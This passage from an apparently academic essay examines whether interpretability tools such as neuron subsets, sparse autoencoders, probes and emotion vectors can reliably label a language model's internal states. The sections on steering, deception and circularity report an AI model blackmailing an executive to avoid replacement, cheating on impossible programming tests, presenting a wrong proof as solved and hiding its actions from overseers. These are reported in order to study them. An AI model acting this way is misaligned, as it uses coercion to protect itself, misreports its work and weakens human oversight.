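The uncertainty is also zero in the last row, because *a* fixes the label there by the opposite rule. If we pool equal numbers of reviews from the top and bottom rows, *a* gives no information about the label. Accuracy on one distribution therefore can't show that a set of measurements is sufficient. Holding back some of the reviews for testing doesn't help, since they come from the same source and contain the same amount of irony.

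The third row is also a problem for methods that select features one at a time. If both features are random, neither alone carries any information about the label, so a ranking by individual usefulness would discard both, even though together they determine the label exactly.

Better evidence comes from data in which the unmeasured features vary, or from interventions that make them vary. If the label is visible in the output, we could take two inputs with the same measurements and replace the unmeasured part of one activation pattern with that of the other. If the label changes, the measurements don't fix it across the wider set of patterns that includes such swaps. They may still fix it for the patterns that inputs actually produce, since a swap may create a combination that no input produces.

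### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

The criterion by which Mele and colleagues selected neurons is called mapping entropy. It starts from the probability *p*(*x*) of each sign pattern *x*. Keeping only some of the neurons merges the patterns into groups. The researchers then build an estimate *q*(*x*) from the groups alone by dividing each group's probability equally among its members, and measure how far the estimate is from the original:

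*S* = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)).

Suppose two neurons produce the patterns (+, +), (+, −), (−, +) and (−, −) with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If we keep only the first neuron, each of its signs has probability 0.5, which we divide into 0.25 and 0.25. The mapping entropy is

0.8 × ln(0.4 / 0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.1 / 0.25) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats,

where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Low mapping entropy does not mean that the kept neuron determines the discarded one, as we can see by changing the probabilities.

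| Probabilities of the four patterns | Second sign guessed correctly from the first | Mapping entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 80% | 0.193 |
| 0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49 | 98% | 0.595 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 100% | 0 |

In the top row, the kept neuron carries no information about the other, yet the mapping entropy is zero because the merged patterns are equally common. If the label were the sign of the second neuron, we could predict it from this description no better than chance. The mapping entropy in the bottom row is zero because we divide each group's probability only among patterns that occur. Dividing it among all conceivable patterns would give 0.693.

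Mele and colleagues tested the criterion on networks whose correct reduction they knew. A "teacher" network with two or five hidden neurons produced outputs for random inputs, and a "student" network had five times as many hidden neurons as its teacher. They first built students by hand, using five exact copies of each teacher neuron. The best subsets of 2 out of 10 and 5 out of 25 neurons contained one copy of each teacher neuron, which is the smallest set that can reproduce the output.

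Students that learned from the teacher's outputs ended up with near-copies of its neurons, whose weights had an average mismatch of about 4%. Even so, the selected subsets didn't cover the teacher's neurons evenly until they included 4 of the 10 neurons or 15 of the 25. One near-copy of each teacher neuron would be enough to reproduce the output closely, so these subsets are larger than the output requires. As Mele and colleagues note, mapping entropy depends on whether neurons are statistically distinguishable, and slight differences between copies are enough to make them so.

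In Mele and colleagues' classifier of random signals, a subset of neurons can contain the label even when the network's own readout doesn't recover it. Either class of 15 neurons, those with a restricted stretch of input or the wave-like ones, separates the two kinds of signal. But the network's answer depends on whether the output is above zero, and with this threshold either class alone would get only about half of the answers right, because removing neurons shifts all the outputs in one direction. If one kind of signal now gave outputs near 1 and the other near 3, a threshold of 0 would give both the same label, while a threshold of 2 would separate them. Mele and colleagues therefore refitted the threshold after each reduction.

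The preferred class changed during training, except in very small subsets. After 100 passes through the training data, the mapping entropy was about 0.26 for the restricted neurons and 0.31 for the wave-like ones. After 1,000 passes, it was about 0.38 for the restricted neurons and between 0.31 and 0.33 for the others.

### Why redundant neurons can be left out

Networks often encode the same property in many places. Suppose 100 neurons each carry a signal of +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. The sign of a single neuron matches the signal 69% of the time, the sign of the average of five neurons 87%, and that of twenty neurons 99%. Twenty neurons therefore identify the signal nearly as well as all 100, and it doesn't matter which twenty we pick. But if only one of the 100 neurons carries information about some other property, a random set of twenty will miss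 it 80% of the time.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied 30 trained models in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* and found that image classifiers have much of this redundancy. They picked random neurons from the last layer before the output and trained a new linear classifier on them for a different set of pictures. In one ResNet50 network with 2,048 neurons in that layer, a random 20% came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The share of neurons needed to keep 90% of the full accuracy varied greatly with the task.

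| Pictures to classify | Classes | Share of neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% |
| Pets | 37 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50% |
| Flowers | 102 | 80% |

About 200 random neurons are therefore nearly enough to distinguish cats from aeroplanes, but far too few to distinguish 102 kinds of flower. The redundancy also depended on the layer's width. When the researchers trained a version of the network with only eight neurons in its last layer, they needed nearly all eight.

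Nanda and colleagues tried only five random subsets of each size, but the five gave almost the same accuracy. Subsets of more than about 20% were also nearly as accurate as the same number of principal components. So a large enough random sample captures most of the variation that any set of that size could.

As Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, the losses were concentrated in a few classes, which average accuracy does not show. A subset that keeps 90% of the accuracy may therefore be adequate for most state labels and useless for one of them. The method also trains a new classifier for each subset, so it measures what information the neurons contain, not whether the original network could work with them alone.

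### What the reconstruction error contains

Dropping neurons at random omits information regardless of its meaning, while an SAE's omissions are more systematic. In the earlier example with two neurons, where the first depends on the language and the second decides the answer, an SAE with a strict penalty keeps only the language. It rebuilds the pattern (10, −1) as (10, 0), so its reconstruction error, (0, −1), contains all the information about the answer.

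In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether SAE errors can be predicted from the activations, which would be impossible if the errors were random noise. They used hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and collected about 247,000 activation patterns. They fitted linear maps from the patterns to the errors on part of the data and checked the fit on the rest. In most cases, the maps explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error. They explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the full error vector, which includes direction as well as size.

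Shrinkage could produce some of this predictability. If an SAE returned every pattern 10% too short, the error would be 10% of the pattern and a linear map would predict it perfectly. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original patterns, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. It seems more likely that SAEs consistently fail to reconstruct certain regions of activation space.

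Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear map could predict fell as the dictionary grew, while the rest stayed about the same, provided the number of active features did not change. Engels and colleagues suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would eventually learn. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained for the unpredictable part and 54% for the predictable part.

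Both parts of the SAE's error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced a Gemma model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, its next-token predictions got worse. Adding either part of the error back improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size. So the list of active features leaves out information that the network uses, though we can't tell from this average effect which state labels depend on that information.

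The size of an SAE's error doesn't determine which information is lost either. Suppose both activations in a pattern are equally likely to be 1 or −1. If one SAE drops the first and another drops the second, both have a squared error of 1, but each loses a different label. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves more generally that SAEs with equal error and equal sparsity can differ in which properties a newly fitted linear probe can read from their reconstructions.

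Deshpande also tried to train SAEs that preserve more of these properties, by adding a training term that compares the predictions of linear probes fitted to the original activations with those of probes fitted to the reconstructions. In three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, the term cut disagreement between the probes' predictions by about 11% without increasing the reconstruction error. However, some probe targets became harder to read in every group of tokens tested, and the new SAEs did worse on a task that involves working out which of two people a sentence refers to. With artificial data, giving a chosen family of labels more weight during training reduced the distortion of those labels by about 25%, but this requires deciding in advance which labels matter.

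Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the data well but recovered only three of the features, while TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more frequent than others, the share TopK recovered fell to 43%, and the SAEs found almost none of the rare features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that when an SAE is allowed to activate fewer features than the data contain, a dictionary of wrong, mixed features can reconstruct the data better than the true one.

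### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

The irony example suggests that a reduced description may work on familiar data and fail elsewhere. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this by running simplified networks alongside the originals. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket still open.

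The researchers then simplified the queries and keys in the second attention layer, which determine which positions the layer attends to. One method projected them onto the few directions that best summarise a sample of training strings. With four directions, the simplified network's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on bracket arrangements that had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The reduced vectors seem to have kept coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that are needed for the new arrangements.

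Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to the best-matching position instead of spreading its attention. The simplified network agreed closely with the original except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied only the simplified network would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

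The results partly carried over to networks trained on Java code. Agreement was lower on other programming languages, especially for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and 61% in an unseen language. But deeper nesting within Java caused no clear drop, perhaps because other clues in human-written code indicate which bracket comes next. These networks were small. Friedman and colleagues note that choosing the directions from a wider range of data might narrow the gaps.

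Wider data won't help if an important feature varies too little for the method to keep it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy and one hard feature. With only two principal components kept, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

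### Wrong mechanisms from partial recordings

Neuroscientists face a stricter version of the problem because they can record only a small fraction of the neurons in most circuits. They often fit an artificial network to the recordings and study that network instead of the circuit. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tests this practice on simulated circuits with known mechanisms.

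In one study, researchers simulated two circuits that keep a running total of an input. One is a line attractor, which holds the total in a pattern of activity that sustains itself. The other is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern passes the signal to the next and none sustains itself. The researchers fitted a model with five internal variables to recordings from 5% of the neurons in each circuit. Both models matched the recordings very well, but both looked like line attractors, even though one of the circuits was a chain. A model with so few variables can't contain a long chain, so it can only produce a long memory through activity that sustains itself.

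The formula that Qian and colleagues derive for long recordings shows how this happens even with two neurons. Suppose an unrecorded neuron drives a recorded one with strength *w*, both receive random noise of equal strength, and neither excites itself. A model of the recorded neuron alone then estimates its self-excitation as

*w*² / (2 + *w*²).

For *w* = 4 this is 0.89, although the true value is 0. The slow fluctuations come from the hidden neuron, but the model assigns them to the recorded one, so it predicts that a disturbance will fade nine times more slowly than it does. If we pushed the recorded neuron away from its average and waited three of its natural time constants, about 5% of the disturbance would remain in the circuit, but the model would predict 72%. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend testing such mechanisms by direct perturbation. They also find that partial recording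 doesn't produce this illusion in circuits with symmetric connections.

Knowledge of the wiring can make up for some missing information. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which uses a simulated zebrafish circuit, an unconstrained model relied on spurious feedback within one population of neurons. A model that was also told which connections existed, but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of influences correctly. But *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that reconstructions from a very sparse sample of neurons can differ widely from the truth even when the equations are known.

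Researchers who study artificial networks can record every activation and change any of them, so they can check for such errors directly. They risk the same errors again when they fit a model of the dynamics to a few features or cluster labels and treat everything else as noise.

### When a record over time replaces missing measurements

A sequence of readings can sometimes identify a state that a single reading can't. Suppose a point moves around a circle by 90 degrees per step, and we measure only its horizontal position, the cosine of its angle. The reading is 0.5 at both 60 and 300 degrees, so one measurement can't distinguish them. One step later the readings are −0.87 and 0.87, so two successive measurements can.

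Takens' theorem, which Floris Takens published in 1981, generalises this. Suppose a system's states form a smooth, bounded space of *d* dimensions, and a fixed, smooth and reversible rule determines each next state. For almost any smooth measurement of a single quantity, 2*d* + 1 successive readings then identify the state. The circle has one dimension, so the theorem guarantees that three readings are enough, although two suffice here.

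"Almost any" excludes measurements that share a symmetry with the dynamics. For example, if a system doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, measuring the distance from 1/2 never distinguishes x from 1 − x, because the two numbers remain mirror images around 1/2 after every step. The hidden part of the state also has to influence the readings eventually. If irony never affected the wording of later reviews, we couldn't detect it from any record of the wording. The theorem also assumes exact readings. In practice, a little noise can hide the small differences that separate two states.

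A successful reconstruction identifies the state without explaining what drives it. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) makes this distinction using a standard model of a nerve cell, whose voltage depends on ion channels that a voltage recording doesn't show. The study tested whether models trained on current and voltage could recover the hidden states and their dynamics, and concluded that recovering the states doesn't guarantee that a trained model has the correct mechanism.

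Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in a transformer. If each layer counts as a time step, the update rule changes at every step, and there are too few steps. The residual vector in Gemma 3-4B has 2,560 dimensions, so the guarantee could require 5,121 readings, but the model has only 34 layers. Fewer readings would be enough if the vectors stayed close to a low-dimensional surface, but one would have to show that first.

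If each new token counts as a time step, the same network runs at every step, but the KV cache grows, so the state doesn't stay within a fixed space. Random sampling of tokens also breaks the assumption that each state determines the next. Recording the tokens as known inputs can fix the sampling problem, because later versions of the theorem allow for outside influences, but it doesn't stop the state from growing. The earlier example of an instruction to switch to French is a problem here too, because the instruction may have almost no effect on the measured features until the switch.

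For a transformer with known weights, the text itself is a simpler record. The tokens so far determine every activation, apart from small rounding differences between computers. They therefore also determine every label defined on the activations, even labels that nobody has found a way to read. Getting a label from the text still requires running the network and knowing which activation patterns the label covers.

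## Whether named states keep their label across contexts

The text so far determines a language model's activations, but nobody can list the activation patterns that count as "desperate". To apply a word from ordinary psychology, researchers collect texts that people would describe with it and look for something the activations on those texts have in common. They then have to test whether the word still fits this shared feature on other texts.

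### How Anthropic measured emotion concepts

The best-known attempt is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), in which Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about a character feeling each emotion, without naming it. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B and describes it in detail, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total.

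The researchers fed the stories back through the model and recorded the activations about two thirds of the way through its layers, averaging them from the 50th token of each story onwards. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. They then removed the directions that accounted for half the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues, and called the result an emotion vector. An emotion's reading is the strength of an activation pattern along its vector.

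An emotion vector describes how stories about one emotion differ from the average emotional story, so it depends on which emotion words are on the list. Adding fifty more words for despair would move the average towards despair and change the "desperate" vector, even if the model and the stories about desperation stayed the same.

The reading is also a number, so using it to label a state requires a threshold. To show where a vector is active, Hollowell shades the tokens whose readings are above that vector's own 90th percentile. By this rule, every emotion is active on about a tenth of all tokens, "lazy" as often as "happy". That works for an illustration, but it doesn't establish how high a reading must be before a model counts as desperate.

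Anthropic's researchers tested the vectors on a large collection of other documents and found each vector's strongest readings in passages that clearly involved its emotion. In another test, a user says how much Tylenol, a painkiller, they have taken and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading just before the model's answer rose and the "calm" reading fell. They changed only the number, so emotional vocabulary can't explain the shift.

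Hollowell's replication supports broad labels better than precise ones. The main axis of variation among Gemma's vectors matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude). But the fear-related vectors overlapped heavily. The 20 strongest passages for each of 16 such vectors made 320 results, which contained only 72 distinct peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Most of the top passages for "desperate", including one from a patent for a combustion engine, had no relevant emotional content, and the readings peaked on words such as "didn't".

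More than half of the 171 emotion vectors had their highest reading on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, and every emotion vector gave clearly higher readings on stories about its emotion than on ordinary text. Hollowell concludes that high readings reliably identify emotional passages but often fall on the wrong tokens within them. A label such as "fear" is therefore safer for a whole passage than for a single token.

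### What steering did to behaviour

Steering showed that the vectors also affect what the model does. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers steered towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% when they steered the opposite way. The released version rarely blackmails anyone. In programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, the model also cheated more often when steered towards "desperate" and less often when steered towards "calm".

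Some other effects also fit the vectors' names. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, as if the model had lost its inhibitions. But whether an emotion is pleasant doesn't predict its effect. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely.

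### The concept, its activation and the model's state

These experiments are good evidence that Claude represents the concept of desperation. Evidence that this representation is active at a given moment depends on the reading at that point in the text, and Hollowell's results suggest that readings are less reliable for single tokens. An active representation would not by itself show that the model is in a desperate state, because the same vector also responds to the desperation of others.

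In the blackmail test, the "desperate" reading rose when Claude read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, and again when Claude, as Alex, reasoned that only seven minutes remained. Even if the two readings were equal, "Claude is desperate" could be true only in the second case, so the reading alone doesn't determine whether that label applies. Anthropic describes the emotion vectors as mainly local, meaning that they track the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming text. When Claude writes a story, for instance, they temporarily track the character's emotions.

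A second measurement could help identify whose emotion it is. According to Williams, the researchers found one set of directions for the emotions of the person speaking in a dialogue and another for those of the other person. But the model used the same two sets for users, fictional characters and its own assistant role, so neither set is specific to Claude's emotions.

Role-play is a problem even when Claude is the speaker. As Williams notes, an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity a mental state in a language model would belong to. Their candidates include the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs through a single conversation, and others based on the persona it adopts. If such states belong to personas, Alex might be desperate even if Claude is not.

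A lasting emotional state might also exist in the KV cache, which the vectors don't measure. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 attention links to earlier positions. A low "desperate" reading at the latest token therefore doesn't rule out that something like desperation persists and affects later text.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) compares the emotion vectors with published standards for when an internal state represents something. Steering meets the requirement that the model use the state, but only in the weak sense that changing the state alters behaviour. Researchers have not systematically tested whether emotion readings stay the same when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. They also haven't shown that one way of reading an emotion works across different subjects. Testing either would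 directly check whether a label keeps its meaning.

### Comparison with emotions in living things

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross published their critique in June 2026. In their view, emotions interpret a situation in context and reorganise how the whole system processes information. When a person is frightened, for example, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a system to have a body or conscious feelings to count as having functional emotions. They accept that Claude partly interprets situations in context, but they find no evidence of reorganisation across the whole system and conclude that Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts without having functional emotions.

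They also object to treating a consistent vector as a sign of an emotion, because brain activity during fear varies between people and occasions. This objection seems weaker. Averaging activations over 1,200 stories would produce a "fear" vector however much the individual patterns varied, so the vector's existence doesn't show that they were uniform. Variation is also compatible with a coarse state, which covers many activation patterns by definition. It is a problem only if no measurement separates instances of fear from everything else.

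The objection about reorganisation is more serious, but Goldenberg and Gross overstate the case for it. They say that every pass through the network has a fixed computational structure and that attention doesn't narrow. The sequence of operations is fixed, but a transformer recalculates its attention weights from the activations at every token. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave each emotion-related word in a user's message 1.89 times as much attention as other words while it wrote its reply. This doesn't establish that an emotional state redirected the attention, since emotional words may be more relevant to the reply. A better test would steer the model towards "afraid" and measure whether attention narrows to threats in the same text.

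Chandaria and colleagues propose a similar test of whether the vectors do more than imitate human expression. To pass, the vectors would have to change how the model works on a task, for example by making it explore less or notice shortcuts more. The increase in cheating under "desperate" steering is consistent with such a change, but the steering could also have increased cheating directly.

Williams looks for a different kind of evidence, based on how pleasant states motivate us to continue or repeat something and unpleasant ones motivate us to stop or avoid it. The blackmail experiments don't test this systematically, and the researchers steered only with particular emotions, not along the general axis from unpleasant to pleasant.

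### The same emotions in other datasets and languages

A label should also work for texts unlike the stories that defined it. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested this with Llama 3.1 and two other model families. They started with neutral sentences that a language model had rewritten to express different emotions, and found the directions along which the activations varied most. They then compared the emotional subspace formed by these directions with activations from eight collections of human-written text, including English Reddit comments, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Hindi short stories.

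The average activation for an emotion pointed in nearly the same direction in the artificial and the human-written data. Cosine similarities averaged between 0.83 and 0.94, with little difference between English and other languages. But classifiers that used only the subspace identified the emotion of individual human-written texts 39% to 47% of the time.

Average readings can agree across datasets even when individual readings are unreliable labels. Suppose readings average 1 for angry texts and −1 for sad ones, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. The averages over 1,000 texts of each kind would be almost the same in every dataset, but the sign of a single reading would give the right emotion only 58% of the time. Some of the errors Reichman and colleagues found may also come from the human labels, since readers often disagree about the emotion in a short comment. Their results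 support a shared arrangement of emotions across languages, but don't show that one reading can reliably label one text.

### Features that miss similar texts

Sparse autoencoder features get their names from the texts that activate them. Those texts can show what a feature responds to but not what it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore measured a feature's sensitivity, which is the share of new, similar texts that also activate it. To get the new texts, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature and asked for ten similar ones. This method doesn't use a written description of the feature, so a poor description can't lower the score.

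In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features scored well. But of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. People judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it, so most of the failures came from the features rather than from badly written passages.

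A feature with low sensitivity can be a poor basis for a state label even if it is right whenever it is active. Suppose one in ten requests to a model is harmful, and a "harmful request" feature is active on half of the harmful ones and on nothing else. When it is active, the request is certainly harmful. When it is inactive, the chance that the request is harmful falls only from 10% to about 5%. If the feature were active on 90% of harmful requests, the chance would fall to about 1%. "Some harmful requests" would be a more accurate label for the first feature, but nobody could specify which harmful requests activate it.

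One known cause is absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs that fit both. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, in all seven SAE designs they tested. They had to exclude rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These made up 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, so the scores mainly describe simpler and more common features.

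### What a model says about its own state

One can also ask the model what state it is in. Williams describes a 2026 study of 56 models in which Ren and colleagues put pairs of conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in them, then asked which had made it happier. Separately, they asked it to rate each conversation from 1 to 7. The comparisons were consistent enough to rank the conversations on a single scale. In twelve models whose activations were available, a probe predicted the choices almost as well as that scale did (82.9% compared with 84.6%). But the average correlation between the ratings and the comparisons across 42 models was only 0.47, so the label "happy" depends partly on how one asks. The correlation was higher for more capable models.

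A model's report of its state can reflect only the parts of an activation pattern that influence later tokens, which may exclude some of what a probe can read. Other information may affect behaviour without appearing in what the model writes. When Anthropic's researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated and filled its text with capitalised outbursts. When they increased "desperate", it cheated just as much, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. In those cases, anyone labelling the state from the text alone would have missed the increase in "desperate".

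Reports can also be accurate about the conversation without revealing anything about the model's state. A model that reads a transcript full of insults can infer, as any reader could, that the assistant in it ought to be unhappy. Williams warns that a model might even have consistent beliefs about its own pleasant and unpleasant states when it has none.

One way to test this is to steer the model along a known vector and ask it how it feels. If its answer changes, the model may have detected its own state, or the vector may only have made some words more likely. Steering towards "angry" makes the text that follows angrier in general, so the model may answer "angry" without having detected anything about its state. An answer such as "something is making me choose angry words", in otherwise calm text, would be harder to explain by the vector's effect on word choice.

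### Why "deceptive" is a harder label

A false statement may be an honest mistake. To call it deceptive, we need to know that the speaker believes something else and intends to mislead, and researchers have to infer both when the speaker is a language model.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on a dataset where a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This definition uses the usual correct answer as a proxy for the model's belief and the instruction as a proxy for its intention, and either proxy can fail. A model that answers a plain question correctly may make a genuine mistake when the same question comes up in a long story, and that mistake would count as a lie if the prompt included an instruction to deceive. The definition also excludes lies the model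 tells without being instructed to. And if the honest examples contain no instruction to deceive, a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction instead of the lie.

Probing for beliefs directly is no easier. Zare cites Herrmann and Levinstein, who argue that a probe trained only for accuracy can't distinguish truth from other properties that correlate with it in the training data. A deception probe that relies on a belief probe has the same problem.

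Deception doesn't require a false statement. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses an episode from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. The wider interval may be true, so a definition of deception based on wrong answers would miss it. Anthropic found that SAE features with names such as "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion" were active during such episodes. This is useful evidence, but a concealment feature may also be active when a model reads about someone else hiding something, just as the "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's emails.

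### Whether the labels are circular

If "desperate" only means "has a high reading on the desperate vector", the vector fixes the label by definition, and we learn nothing about desperation. Anthropic computed the vectors as differences of means, and Peiris makes a related objection to this method. Stories about desperate people tend to involve someone with few options and much to lose, so the vector may track that situation rather than an emotion.

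To avoid circularity, a label must be checked against something that wasn't used to define it. New stories written in the same way are a weak check. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, and averaged the vectors of all the words in each story. Using these averages, Barenholtz correctly identified a new story's emotion from twelve options 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance, even though the stories didn't name the emotion. Success on new stories may therefore reflect little more than the vocabulary that goes with each emotion.

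The Tylenol test is stronger because only the dose changes, and Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't test such cases. Steering provides independent evidence, since how the "desperate" vector was built doesn't guarantee that it will affect blackmail.

Williams also describes an experiment by Han and colleagues that used no emotional stories. They trained a small Qwen model to navigate a maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The difference in activations between good and bad outcomes also tracked whether the model answered unrelated maths questions correctly. The good and bad ends of this direction fell on the pleasant and unpleasant sides of the emotion vectors' main axis, though the cosine similarity between the direction and the axis was only 0.12. This gives some independent support to a label like "going well" or "going badly", but not to "desperate".

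None of these checks separates desperation from having few options left, because an overdose, an impossible task and a threat of replacement involve both. Peiris argues that the situation explains more. While Claude Mythos Preview was attempting an impossible proof, its "desperate" reading rose, then fell once the model settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented the result, which was wrong. Peiris considers this satisfaction anomalous for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, and their emotions also follow the situation as they see it.

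Peiris proposes a more decisive test on the episodes in which the model concealed its actions. If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are active, a monitor that tracks only emotions would miss the behaviour. Anthropic's report gives SAE results for these episodes but no emotion readings.

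## Whether there is one right level of detail

When a network faces an impossible programming task or a threat of replacement, we can say it is in the same state, "desperate", in both cases, or in two different states that call for different actions. Both descriptions may fit the same activations. If the network has one right level of detail, one description is better regardless of what we want to know; otherwise, the choice depends on our purpose.

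### The argument against a privileged grain

The argument that no grain is privileged has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many partitions of one network meet a reasonable criterion.
2. These partitions group the activation patterns differently.
3. Nothing in the network selects one criterion over the others.
4. Therefore, whether two activation patterns are "the same state" depends on the purpose of the description.

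There is good evidence that many partitions qualify. Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in networks that compute only XOR. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, airplanes and dogs counted as one state when grouped by the network's own label, but as two when grouped by a new classifier. Most of this evidence comes from small networks and from applying one criterion at a time. Combining criteria might leave fewer partitions.

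The partitions don't always conflict. Two feature dictionaries can sort the patterns into the same groups, as the property and object dictionaries did for the pictures of cubes and eggs. One partition may also be finer than another, in which case they differ only in detail. The OR and AND readings of a single neuron are harder to reconcile, because neither partition is finer than the other.

The most disputed claim is that nothing in the network determines which criterion to use. Even if it is true, it doesn't follow that every description is equally good. For example, once researchers choose to predict blackmail, how well a given partition of the network's states predicts it depends on the network.

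### Levels that a network might pick out

One possible objective criterion for singling out a level of description is that it be closed, meaning that the coarse state predicts later coarse states as well as the full microstate does. Whether a partition is closed depends on the system, not on anyone's interests. Most partitions fail this test, but several may pass.

Suppose a network has two neurons, each with the value + or −. At every step, the first changes sign with probability 0.1 and the second independently changes sign with probability 0.3. There are seven ways to sort the four activation patterns into two groups. The three that sort them into two pairs are closed, and the four that put a single pattern on its own are not.

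| Label | Chance that the label changes | (+, +) and (+, −) | (+, +) and (−, −) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first neuron | 0.10 | same state | different states |
| Sign of the second neuron | 0.30 | different states | different states |
| Whether the signs match | 0.34 | different states | same state |

The dynamics therefore rule out four of the seven partitions but don't single out one of the remaining three. We could choose the label that lasts longest, the sign of the first neuron, but we would be adding that criterion ourselves.

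Another candidate is the algorithm the network carries out. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that handles new inputs well must have learned some of the structure in its training data. They argue that its internal computations therefore amount to a unique explanation of its outputs, which they call the ur-explanation. A researcher's account is faithful to the extent that its values for each layer match the network's activations over some distribution of data.

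Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. A program that sorts names can use any of several algorithms, and each can run on many kinds of computer. If a network used one sorting algorithm, an account based on another would be unfaithful, even if the two algorithms always produced the same list.

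This is a good reason to reject accounts that match only the outputs, but it doesn't determine the right level of detail. A full list of activations matches the network perfectly but explains very little, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they describe. Someone then has to decide how much mismatch to accept in return for a shorter account. Their view also depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. The atomic features of Peng and colleagues would be another natural unit, if their postulate holds for language models.

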